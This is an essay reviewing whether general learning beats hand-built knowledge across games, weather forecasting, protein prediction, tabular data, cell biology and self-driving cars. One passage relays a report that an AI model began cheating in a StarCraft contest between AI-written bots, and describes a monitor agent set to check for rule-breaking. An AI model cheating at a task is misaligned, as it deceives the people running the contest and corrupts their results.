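In October 2026 four AI agents from Google DeepMind finished Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building, by killing its final monster, the Ender Dragon. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*) gave the agents a one-paragraph description of the goal and no strategy. The agents wrote 2,783 short programs and won after 27 hours. The run cost about \$520 at the model's introductory list price.

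The agents worked out many things for themselves that programmers used to supply. To reach the dragon, players must find an underground stronghold, and the game provides an object that flies towards it when thrown. One agent threw the object from two places, recorded both directions and calculated where the lines crossed. That point was 43 metres from the right room, which was more than a kilometre from the agents' base. When one agent discovered a fault in a crafting command, it warned the others, and all four later used a function that avoided the fault, in a total of 655 programs.

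People had still written an important part of the system. The agents controlled their characters through Mineflayer, a free library for Minecraft bots, and a route-planning plugin. Mineflayer has commands for walking, digging and crafting, and reports exactly which blocks are nearby, even behind solid rock. It also gave the agents the dragon's internal state, which a human player can't see. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from the picture on the screen, with a keyboard and mouse, remains much harder.

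The team died 605 times. Characters in Minecraft come back to life, so each death lost the team time and equipment but didn't end the game. A team that made mistakes at the same rate would have no hope in NetHack, where death is permanent. The researchers also used the Easy setting and describe only one run. In a separate 141-hour test, GPT-6 Astra got further than other AI systems but didn't finish, according to *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* in Tom's Hardware.

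A volunteer project had already killed the dragon on 15 September, on the harder Normal setting, with a more hand-designed system. It used a single agent running the model Claude Opus 5, and its designers had given the model 37 high-level tools for Minecraft. DeepMind's later run won without such tools.

### Do hand-designed harnesses still pay?

NetHack and Minecraft are poor tests of whether a model can manage without human advice, because the web is full of guides to both. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The score for a level depends on how many actions the program needs compared with a human:

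score = (human actions ÷ program's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%.

If a person needs 30 actions and the program needs 60, the program scores 25%. A low score can therefore mean that a program solved the levels but took many more actions than a person.

Several groups, including one at Nvidia, have built harnesses for these games. Some contain a lot of advice about how to play. In WorldModeler, for example, the model gets about 600 lines of instructions to write a simulator of each game and keep correcting it. Schema replaces the model's usual tools with twelve special ones, for tasks such as checking a simulator against past moves. Arcgentica divides the work among a manager and four assistants with different jobs.

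Fox and colleagues built a much simpler harness, PRO-LONG, which saves every observation and action in one long file. The model searches the file with code it writes itself. The instructions take about 30 lines. PRO-LONG raised GPT-5.5's average score from 24.0% to 41.2%. Across three models, the average gain was 18 percentage points.

| Model | PRO-LONG | Specialised harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, average of single runs | 41.2% | 45.1% (WorldModeler) |
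| Claude Opus 4.6, average of single runs | 42.4% | 39.0% (Arcgentica) |
| Claude Fable 5, better of two runs | 82.1% | 84.4% (Schema, which also used Opus 4.8) |

Two of the specialised harnesses, WorldModeler and Schema, did slightly better than PRO-LONG but used 5.8 and 4.2 times as many tokens. Fox's group could run PRO-LONG five times for slightly less than the cost of one WorldModeler run. Keeping the best result for each game gave a score of 60.1%, though this comparison favours PRO-LONG somewhat because WorldModeler had only one try.

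The saved file was useful mainly because the model could program. When GPT-5.5 could only read the file, it scored 23.1%, about the same as without a file. A text-search tool raised this to 27.2%, and the ability to run Python raised it to 38.3%. In one game, PRO-LONG's model wrote its own simulator and searched it for routes of more than 50 moves, although nothing in the instructions suggested this. WorldModeler had spelled out the same idea at length.

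PRO-LONG also helped in NetHack. Fox's group had models play the same dungeon five times in a row, with the file carried over from game to game. With GPT-5.6, the best of the five games averaged 24.5% with the file and 13.5% without it. The file made little difference in the first game, when there were no earlier games to draw on.

GPT-6 Astra gives the clearest evidence that the program around a model, called a harness, still matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it saves. With a different harness, Astra scored 99.9%, and the run cost \$19,000 instead of \$26,000. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, explains that the second harness was specific to OpenAI's models and preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one step to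 the next.

This harness raised the score by 37 points, about twice the average gain that Fox and colleagues measured, yet it contained no advice about the games and only stopped the model from losing its own earlier work. The evidence so far favours harnesses that improve a model's memory over harnesses that tell it how to play. Advice still added a few points for the models of early and mid-2026, at a high price. Once a model scores 99.9% on this test, advice can add almost nothing.

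### Is code for one game general?

One could reasonably treat Astra's NetHack harness like AutoAscend, since both are collections of routines useful only for NetHack. If a human programmer had written the harness, it would count as hand-built knowledge, as AutoAscend does.

A general method often produces something specific. AlphaGo Zero's network could only play Go, but the method that trained it is still considered general. A method is more general the less work people have to do when the task changes. The leading hand-written NetHack entries of 2021 ran to many thousands of lines of code, and their programmers would have had to start again for another game. DeepMind's agents received the same general instructions they get for any task, plus a short description of Minecraft and its controls.

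It is hard to say how much Astra owed to other people's work on NetHack. It had the source code, which sets out the rules in great detail. Its training text probably included players' guides and may have included AutoAscend, whose code is public. Sutton now counts this dependence on human text against language models. He would be more impressed by the small network described in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026), which was trained from scratch on another dungeon game and earned 71% of the maximum reward after 20 billion steps of trial and error. ARC-AGI-3 partly answers the objection, because the organisers had kept its games from the public and Astra could not have learned their rules from a guide.

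When a model writes its own code, people may not know how it wins. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) relays a report that Astra started cheating partway through a contest between AI-written bots. DeepMind assigned a fifth agent to look for rule-breaking in the Minecraft run, and the agent found none. Kenny had not read Astra's code, but the game took place on a public server that kept its own record.

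### Verdict

The marks are for Sutton's claim.

| Mark | NetHack (GPT-6 Astra) | Minecraft (Gemini 4 Argon) | ARC-AGI-3 (GPT-6 Astra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Full | Half | Full |
| Date | No date given | No date given | No date given |
| Mechanism | Full | Full | Full |
| Generality | Half | Half | Half |

In 2021 NetHack was an unresolved case, with hand-written programs well ahead. General methods overtook them in 2026, about six years after researchers published the first neural results for the full game. Astra gets full credit for outcome because the 2021 contest ranked entries first by number of wins, and no hand-written program has won a comparable version of the game. Nobody has measured Astra's median score, so a large trial with random characters could still change that mark.

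Minecraft gets half credit for outcome because the agent with 37 hand-designed tools won first on a harder setting. Its generality mark was a close decision. Mineflayer handles much of the seeing and moving, but it contains no plan for winning, so it is closer to built-in features than to a body of knowledge such as Mathlib. The other two systems get half credit for the same reasons as other language models.

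Kenny's January forecast gets no credit for mechanism. Astra did need a good harness, but no person had to design it.

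## Weather, proteins, tables and cells: where specialised models hold out

Weather forecasting is one of the five fields that Thompson and colleagues studied. Its traditional programs solve physicists' equations and use faster computers to solve them in finer detail, so the field isn't a clear test of hand-built knowledge against computing power. A learned model that beats such a program has beaten a method that also improves as computing gets cheaper, whereas Cyc's hand-written assertions hardly benefited from cheaper computing.

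### Two ways to forecast the weather

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how the temperature, wind, pressure and moisture in each box will change over the next few minutes. It then starts again from the new values. One of its many calculations is how the wind carries heat:

change in temperature = −(wind speed × temperature gradient × time)

Suppose the wind blows eastward at 10 metres a second, and the air is 1°C warmer for every 100 km further east. In an hour the wind moves the air 36 km, so a fixed point cools by 0.36°C.

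Smaller boxes usually make the forecast more accurate, but doubling the horizontal resolution takes roughly eight times the compute, according to *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026). The model needs twice as many boxes in each horizontal direction and time steps half as long. If computing prices fell at Moravec's rate, a fixed budget would pay for one doubling of resolution every four and a half years.

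A learned model also starts from a grid of current conditions, but it is not given the equations. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, learned from about four decades of past weather by predicting the state of the atmosphere six hours later. To forecast ten days ahead, it makes 40 such predictions in a row, each starting from the one before.

Forecasters usually want a range of possible outcomes, so they run an ensemble, a set of slightly varied forecasts. In July 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs the leading physics-based model, began issuing a learned ensemble of 51 forecasts every cycle. ECMWF (2025) reported that the learned ensemble beat physics-based ensembles on many measures, by up to 20%, while running over ten times faster and using about a thousandth of the energy. Its grid was coarser, at 31 km compared with 9 km.

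### Where learned models lead

By September 2026 learned models had largely closed that gap in detail. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) presented a Google model that forecasts surface conditions on a grid of about 10 km. At weather stations the model had not trained on, its short-range temperature forecasts had up to 40% lower error than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, on a measure that compares the whole predicted range with what happened.

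For rain, the model's lead depended on how the rain was measured. Its error was up to 60% lower against satellite estimates, 30% lower against US ground radar and 10% lower against rain gauges. The gauges are a fairer test because the model was trained on the same kind of satellite estimates. Rasp and colleagues left extreme rainfall for later work.

The model's forecasts of the upper atmosphere were about as accurate as its predecessor's had been six hours closer to the event. The predecessor was little more than a year old. Weather forecasting traditionally gained about one day of lead time per decade, or 2.4 hours a year, so progress on this measure is now roughly twice as fast.

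Learned models have also done well at predicting hurricane tracks. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues found in their *Forecast Verification Report* (2026) that in the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's ensemble slightly beat the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. This is a demanding comparison because the center's forecasters can consult many models. Some learned models have had more trouble with intensity. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's learned model predicted tracks better than its physics-based one but showed essentially no skill at predicting intensity.

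*Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* tested GraphCast and another learned model, Pangu-Weather, on storms that hit Britain in February 2020. Both predicted surface winds at least as well as the average of ECMWF's ensemble, but their errors in physically linked quantities were less closely related than the physical model's. This suggests that they had not fully learned how those quantities depend on each other.

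### Record-breaking weather

Learned weather models train on past weather, so record-breaking events test how well they forecast conditions outside their training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast. They counted a record whenever a grid square passed its 1979–2017 extreme for that calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave could produce thousands of them.

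The learned models mostly did better than the physical model across all days, but the physical model had smaller errors on record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The further an event exceeded the old record, the more the learned models underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues think these models behave as if they had a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in their training data, whereas the laws of physics still apply in conditions nobody has seen.

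Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, replied that the comparison was unfair. Developers trained those learned models to minimise squared error, which leads a model to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 38°C, and tomorrow has a 20% chance of reaching 40°C and an 80% chance of reaching 30°C. The average is 32°C, so the learned model doesn't predict a record. A single physical run would predict 40°C in about a fifth of such cases, as often as it occurs.

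This explains why the learned models predicted too few records, but not why their errors were larger. On days that reach 40°C, the average forecast is 8°C too low, for a squared error of 64. A physical run with the same information would be right a fifth of the time and 10°C too low otherwise, for a mean squared error of 80. The physical model must have had some other advantage on record days, such as finer detail or a tendency to run warm. Zhang and colleagues checked for such a tendency by looking at cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and the physical model still did better.

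Scoring probabilities instead of single values gives a different result. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) used one statistical procedure to convert forecasts for 2020 from the same four models into probabilities. GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative about extremes in most settings, including at record-breaking levels. The procedure used the actual outcomes to make the conversion, so the result shows how much useful information each forecast contained, not how well it would have served the public uncorrected.

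Wessel and colleagues compared full ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022. They included a version of ECMWF's ensemble with a standard statistical correction, which is closer to what weather services publish.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | Baseline | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
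| GenCast (learned) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 24% | 9–17% |

Even this result depends on which reconstruction of the weather is used as the truth. One widely used reconstruction contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and another contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The learned ensembles clearly won on the second, which resembled their most recent training data, and had mixed results on the first. They also won at 5,778 weather stations, by 7% to 19%. Learned models now appear to lead on record heat, but one year of temperatures doesn't show whether they also lead on record wind or rain.

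### The physics inside learned forecasts

Most learned weather models still depend on physics-based models for their training data and starting conditions. Weather stations are far apart, and satellites measure temperature and moisture only indirectly. Forecasting centres fill the gaps by combining observations with a recent physics-based forecast, a process called data assimilation. If the forecast for a place is 20°C and a thermometer there reads 22°C, a centre that gives the thermometer three times as much weight would estimate 21.5°C. Data assimilation produces a complete map of the atmosphere, called an analysis.

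WeatherNext 3 also takes in raw satellite images, but it starts from ECMWF's physics-based analyses and was trained on a series of them going back to 1959. Its developers found large errors in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. They reduced these errors by adding 2,000 artificial stations for every hour of training data, with readings taken from the analyses.

Some researchers are trying to remove this dependence. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ObsCast, a regional model trained only on observations. Over the United States, it generally beat the government's physics-based models up to 18 hours ahead, although one of them was slightly better for temperature after 14 hours. ObsCast did worst near the Canadian border because it had too little information about weather arriving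 from outside the region.

Forecasting the whole globe many days ahead is harder, and Zhao and colleagues say that global models trained only on observations still lag well behind physics-based ones. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a global prototype that now runs every day on the latest 30 hours of observations. If such a model matched the best existing forecasts, machine-learned forecasting would no longer depend on the physicists' equations at all.

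### AlphaFold 2 and plainer networks

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose folded shape largely determines what it does. The physical laws behind folding are known, but simulating them atom by atom usually takes far too much computing. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 instead learned from the roughly 170,000 shapes that laboratories had already worked out. In the 2020 round of CASP, the field's main contest, AlphaFold 2's typical error was 0.96 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Jumper, Evans and colleagues described the system in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021).

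AlphaFold 2 had a lot of built-in structure. It compared each protein with related ones from other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together are often in contact. It also kept a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and updated the entries in groups of three. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 4 from C, then A and C can't be more than 9 apart. The network had to learn how to use such relationships, but its designers made sure it considered them. This takes a lot of computation, since a chain of 300 amino acids has 90,000 entries and 27 million groups of three.

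Later systems dropped some of these parts. AlphaFold 3 (2024) kept the triangles but removed a component built to treat a rotated protein as the same protein. It learned to do this from randomly rotated examples instead. Meta's ESMFold replaced the comparison with related proteins with a language model trained on protein sequences. *SimpleFold* (2025) used only general-purpose transformer blocks, with no pair table or triangles.

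The usual measure of accuracy is the TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect match. These are approximate averages on two standard tests.

| Test | AlphaFold 2 | ESMFold | SimpleFold, largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEO 2022 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CASP14, with harder proteins | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The plain network nearly matched AlphaFold 2 on the easier test but was well behind on the harder one. It had about 3 billion parameters, some thirty times as many as AlphaFold 2, and used a protein language model to represent each sequence. Most of its roughly 9 million training structures were predictions by earlier systems, including AlphaFold 2. The plain network could do without most of the built-in architecture partly because a specialised network had produced much of its training data, much as physical models produce training data for learned weather forecasts.

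### Where larger protein models stopped improving

Protein language models learn to fill in missing amino acids in millions of natural sequences. Researchers use them to predict whether a mutation will damage a protein, on the assumption that a change the model assigns a low probability is probably harmful. ProteinGym, a collection of 217 sets of laboratory measurements, tests these predictions by comparing the predicted ranking of the mutants with the measured ranking. A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

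Meta's ESM-2 models improved with size up to 650 million parameters, where they scored 0.414, but the score fell to 0.406 at 3 billion parameters and 0.401 at 15 billion. SaProt, which is the same size as the best ESM-2 model but also receives a description of the protein's shape, scored about 0.46. GEMME, a small statistical method with no neural network, also scored about 0.46 by using the evolutionary history of related proteins.

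The larger ESM-2 models were better at predicting natural sequences, their training task, but beyond a certain point this stopped being a good guide to how well they predicted the effects of mutations. One possible explanation, from Hou, Liu and colleagues in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (2025), is that a very large model can assign such a high probability to a natural sequence that it rates nearly every change as improbable, and so distinguishes poorly between harmless and harmful ones. These results count against the claim that scale alone is enough. They are weaker evidence against Sutton, because many of the best methods combine learning with information about shape or evolution.

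### Tables: boosted trees and pre-trained models

Companies and hospitals keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each customer or patient. For years, boosted decision trees were the best general tool for making predictions from these tables. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a borrower has missed a payment, to reach a prediction. Boosting combines hundreds of small trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. Boosting is a general learning method, so the contest is between two kinds of learning rather than between learning and hand-written rules.

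TabPFN, a rival to boosted trees, is a transformer trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. Given a new table, it uses the rows with known answers to predict the rest, without further training. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues tested it on tables of up to 10,000 rows in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025). On tasks where the answer is a category, its normalised score was 0.95, compared with 0.82 for a leading boosted-tree program tuned for four hours. The normalisation sets the best method on each table to 1 and the worst to 0, which can make small differences look large.

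The advantage of pre-trained models over boosted trees shrinks on bigger tables. *TabPFN-2.5* (November 2025) reported that its model beat the boosted-tree program XGBoost on every small or medium-sized classification table tested, and on 87% of those with up to 100,000 rows. XGBoost ran with its default settings, which made it easier to beat than a tuned version. *TabArena* (2025), an independent comparison on 51 tables, found that pre-trained models did best on small tables but that boosted trees were still competitive overall.

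Ordinary language models have done less well with tables. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs, time series and proteins, and found no evidence that language models could generally replace specialised ones. Language models were competitive when few examples were available, but in some of those cases they may have memorised the test tables.

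Rezaee distinguishes four things a model might do with a known regularity in its data, such as the fact that the order of the rows in a table of patients usually doesn't matter.

| Ability | What it would mean for the order of rows |
|---|---|
| Describe | The model can state that the order doesn't matter |
| Preserve | The form in which it receives the table doesn't make the order matter |
| Compute | It gives the same prediction when someone shuffles the rows |
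| Learn | It picks up this behaviour efficiently from a realistic amount of data |

In one experiment that Rezaee cites, researchers gave a language model the same graph and question but changed how they wrote the graph out as text. Accuracy varied by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. In another, researchers removed the language model from three systems for forecasting time series, and the much smaller systems that remained did as well or better.

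The review helps in judging whether one system will replace specialised ones, but it provides less evidence about hand-built knowledge. Rezaee points out that TabPFN contains no language model and that its advantage comes mainly from its artificial training tables, not from a design specific to one kind of data. With modest changes, it can even forecast time series. That is a success for general learning, although people had to decide what the artificial tables should look like.

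### Predicting the effects of gene changes

Single-cell models learn from measurements of which genes are active in millions of individual cells. Their developers hoped that, like language models, they would acquire broad knowledge that could predict the results of new experiments. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested this in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025) by comparing five pre-trained models and two other deep learning systems with some very simple rules.

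In one test, researchers increased the activity of 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. A simple rule predicted the effect of each pair by adding the two single effects. If one change raised a third gene's activity by 2 units on a logarithmic scale and the other lowered it by 0.5, the rule predicted a rise of 1.5. All seven deep learning models had larger errors than this rule. For genes left unchanged in the training data, none of the models consistently beat a simple linear model or the average effect of the other changes.

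Newer work has reopened the question of whether models can beat simple baselines at predicting how cells respond to changes. In June 2025 the Arc Institute introduced State, a model trained on about 170 million ordinary cells and over 100 million cells from experiments, and reported that it beat them. Its main tests covered known changes in new types of cell, which is a different problem from predicting the effects of changes nobody has tried. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025) argues that common error measures favour simply predicting the average, because most genes barely respond to any one change.

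### Slow feedback, scarce data and exact laws

*The FIL Hypothesis* (Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) proposes that general learning methods struggle when feedback is slow. FIL stands for feedback information loop, the time a system waits to find out whether its answer was right. AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million games, and a computer could score each one in less than a second. A million hour-long checks would take 114 years if done one after another, and a million week-long checks would take over 19,000 years.

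In their formula, knowledge can help by raising the chance that each attempt succeeds. With *k* checks running at once, a time budget *B* and a wait of *τ* for each result, a researcher can make M = kB/τ attempts. If each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^M. Ten laboratory benches running day-long tests for 100 days allow 1,000 attempts. If one candidate in 10,000 works, the chance of finding one is about 10%. If a chemist's knowledge raises the rate to one in 1,000, the chance is 63%.

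Rozanov and colleagues tested the idea on writing fast programs for graphics processors, where each check takes minutes. They had language models first produce code that ran, then code that gave correct answers, then code that was fast. This beat methods without the human-designed stages. But the test doesn't cover problems where each check takes weeks. The formula also implies that money can partly replace knowledge, since running a thousand checks in parallel would cut 114 years to six weeks.

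Weather and protein prediction suggest that the success of learning depends more on how many answers are already on record than on how long it takes to get a new one. Checking a ten-day forecast takes ten days, and finding a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months, but learning succeeded in both fields because people had spent decades collecting the answers. Cell biologists have far fewer records of what happens when someone changes a particular combination of genes. Most tables are also small, so TabPFN's developers trained it on synthetic ones.

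Exact physical laws help most where observations are missing. Models built on them estimate the weather between stations and were once better at forecasting unprecedented heat, though they now seem to have lost that advantage. In protein folding, applying the laws directly took too much computation, so knowing them helped much less than having examples. No comparably exact laws describe how a cell responds to a gene change, which is one reason neither general methods nor specialised models have a clear lead there.

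Specialised systems such as WeatherNext and AlphaFold remain common in all these fields, as Goldfeder and colleagues would expect.

### Verdict

The marks are for Sutton's claim. Fields without a clear winner have no marks yet.

| Mark | Weather | Protein shapes | Effects of mutations | Tables | Effects of gene changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Half | Full | Unresolved | Half | Unresolved |
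| Date | No date given | No date given | No date given | No date given | No date given |
| Mechanism | Half | Full | Unresolved | Full | Unresolved |
| Generality | None | Half | Unresolved | Half | Unresolved |

Weather gets half credit for outcome because the leading learned models beat physics-based models only by relying on them for starting conditions and most of their training data. It gets no credit for generality because those data come from a large body of hand-written physics. A global learned model that did as well using observations alone would raise all three marks.

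AlphaFold 2 gets full credit for outcome and mechanism because learning from examples did far better than earlier methods. It gets half credit for generality because its pair table and triangle operations were designed for protein structure. Tabular data gets half credit for outcome because pre-trained models clearly beat boosted trees only on smaller tables.

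## Self-driving cars: end-to-end learning against maps, sensors and rules

Developers of driverless cars also disagree about how much to build in by hand, and their mistakes can kill people. Waymo, founded in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, started with many separate software parts, detailed maps and several kinds of sensor. Tesla is trying to train one neural network that turns camera images into steering and braking. Both companies now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but Waymo's cars have driven more than a hundred times as far this way.

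### Two ways to build a driver

Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres a second (about 34 miles an hour) comes up behind a cyclist who is nearing a parked van. A system made of separate parts would deal with this in a chain:

1. Perception software combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It reports a cyclist 40 metres ahead.
2. Prediction software gives an 80% chance that the cyclist will swing out around the van.
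3. Planning software compares possible paths and picks the one with the lowest cost, counting lost time, hard braking and passing too close.
4. A final check rejects any path that breaks a fixed limit.

One such limit could be the stopping distance, vt + v²/2a, where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate. At 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 26 metres to stop. The check could reject any plan that leaves less room than that.

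Each part may be a trained network, but people decide what information passes between the parts. If they define no category for a load sticking out of a lorry, the planner may never receive that information. They also choose the planner's penalties and the fixed limits.

An end-to-end network takes in images and outputs steering and speed. It can learn by copying what human drivers did in recorded trips, so nobody has to define what a cyclist is. People still choose the cameras, the network's structure and the recordings. When the network makes a mistake, engineers can't easily find out why.

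Tesla adopted end-to-end learning fairly late. According to the release notes for version 12 of its driving software, from around the start of 2024, a single network replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets.

The categories and fixed limits are a better test of Sutton's claim than the use of lidar or maps. The companies' best-known argument, over whether cameras are enough, has little to do with hand-built knowledge, because lidar supplies measurements and a general method can learn from those as well as from pictures. Maps are closer to hand-built knowledge, but Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an AI system that keeps them up to date and a car that uses them as one more input.

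### The forecasts

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made the best-known forecasts in favour of learning from a large fleet. In 2019 he argued that data from customers' cars would give Tesla a decisive lead and that lidar was unnecessary. Rodney Brooks's 2018 forecasts are about the pace of progress and don't favour either design.

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Date mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
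| 2016 | Musk | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | None |
| 2018 | Brooks | A driverless taxi service with fixed stops in a major US city | Not before 2021 | Full |
| 2018 | Brooks | Such services in 10 major US cities | Not before 2025 | Full |
| 2018 | Brooks | Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Open |
| 2018 | Brooks | A driverless taxi service without fixed stops in a major US city | Not before 2032 | None |
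| 2019 | Musk | Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | None |

The last of Brooks's forecasts in the table, about "arbitrary pick and drop off locations, even in a restricted geographical area", is the most disputed. Brooks concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like what he described, eight years early, but he doesn't count it because remote staff help the cars. If such help is allowed, the service took about half the 14 years he had expected, which is too large an error for half credit. His forecast about 50 cities looks safer. Waymo had opened in 14 by September 2026, so it would need more than three times as many by the end of 2027 to prove him wrong.

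Musk's later forecasts also failed. In October 2025 he expected 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year, but in November he spoke only of doubling a fleet of about 30. Other companies' forecasts did no better. Brooks has tracked 20 forecasts that executives made by 2017, and none of the 18 due by 2025 came true on time. Tesla's long delay is therefore only weak evidence against its design in particular.

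In 2025 Brooks forecast that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox would decide whether driverless cars succeed in the United States by 2036, adding that "no one else matters." The forecast remains open, but one of his supporting claims has failed. In January 2026 he thought Tesla was years away from any realistic use of a taxi without a steering wheel, but Tesla began carrying passengers in its purpose-built Cybercab that September.

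Waymo's engineers make a claim about safety but set no deadline for it. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads the company's onboard software, says Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and found they could not meet its safety standard at its scale. Waymo also describes improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver, which is roughly Tesla's approach, as a "false summit". Waymo has worked with both designs, but it also gains if regulators and the public accept its standard.

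### Miles, cities and human help

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million by June 2026 | About 2 million by September 2026 |
| Public service | 14 US cities in September 2026 | Began in Austin, now expanding |
| People in the car to supervise | None | Apparently none in Austin since August 2026 |
| Remote help | Staff advise cars that request it | Operators can intervene |

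Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, gives the number of cities Waymo serves. The article's mileage figure comes from Waymo's safety page and covers only five metropolitan areas. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites California state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in September.

*特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”* (Su, 2026) reports Tesla's mileage from the company's third-quarter results. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) describes the apparent removal of safety monitors in Austin.

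Waymo's and Tesla's services both use human help. Brooks says people believe Waymo's cars call for it every few miles, though the company doesn't publish a figure. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. They sent so many requests for confirmation that replies came late, and waiting cars blocked some junctions. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, by the pseudonymous critic Motorhead (2026), cites five interventions by Tesla's remote operators in federal crash reports. These figures don't show which service needs more help per mile.

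### What the crash figures can show

Waymo compares its crashes with those that police recorded for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The gain varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

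The comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers is good but imperfect. Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for crashes not reported to the police, and adjusts for the districts where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in a peer-reviewed journal. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles partly addresses this, since it compared Waymo's cars with recent models and found 90% fewer injury claims.

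Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, so there are fewer people in them to injure. That can't explain the whole improvement, because airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. Waymo still hasn't driven enough miles to show whether it prevents deaths. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would be involved in only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven.

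Tesla has far less evidence. In July it cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Human drivers in Austin have 0.17 crashes with serious injury per million miles, or about 0.3 per 2 million miles, so a clean record over 2 million miles would show very little. Tesla would need about 18 million miles without such a crash before we could be 95% confident that it had a lower rate than human drivers, because at the human rate the chance of no such crash over that distance is e^(−0.17 × 18), or about 0.05.

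*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months. That count can't be compared with the human figures above, because companies must report even minor contact that causes damage. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes with vehicles or fixed objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour.

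Tesla's 1.74 million subscribers to its supervised system cover far more miles, but they have to watch the road and take over when necessary. Motorhead counts 950 crashes in which airbags opened between January and September, and argues that crashes rose faster than miles. Even if that is right, the crash rate measures the driver and the software together, so we can't use it to judge how the software would do alone.

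### How the designs have converged

Waymo has moved a long way towards learning, and its view is now similar to Sutton's. It describes its early collection of specialised modules as impossible to maintain at scale, and prefers a few large models that let data replace "brittle human priors".

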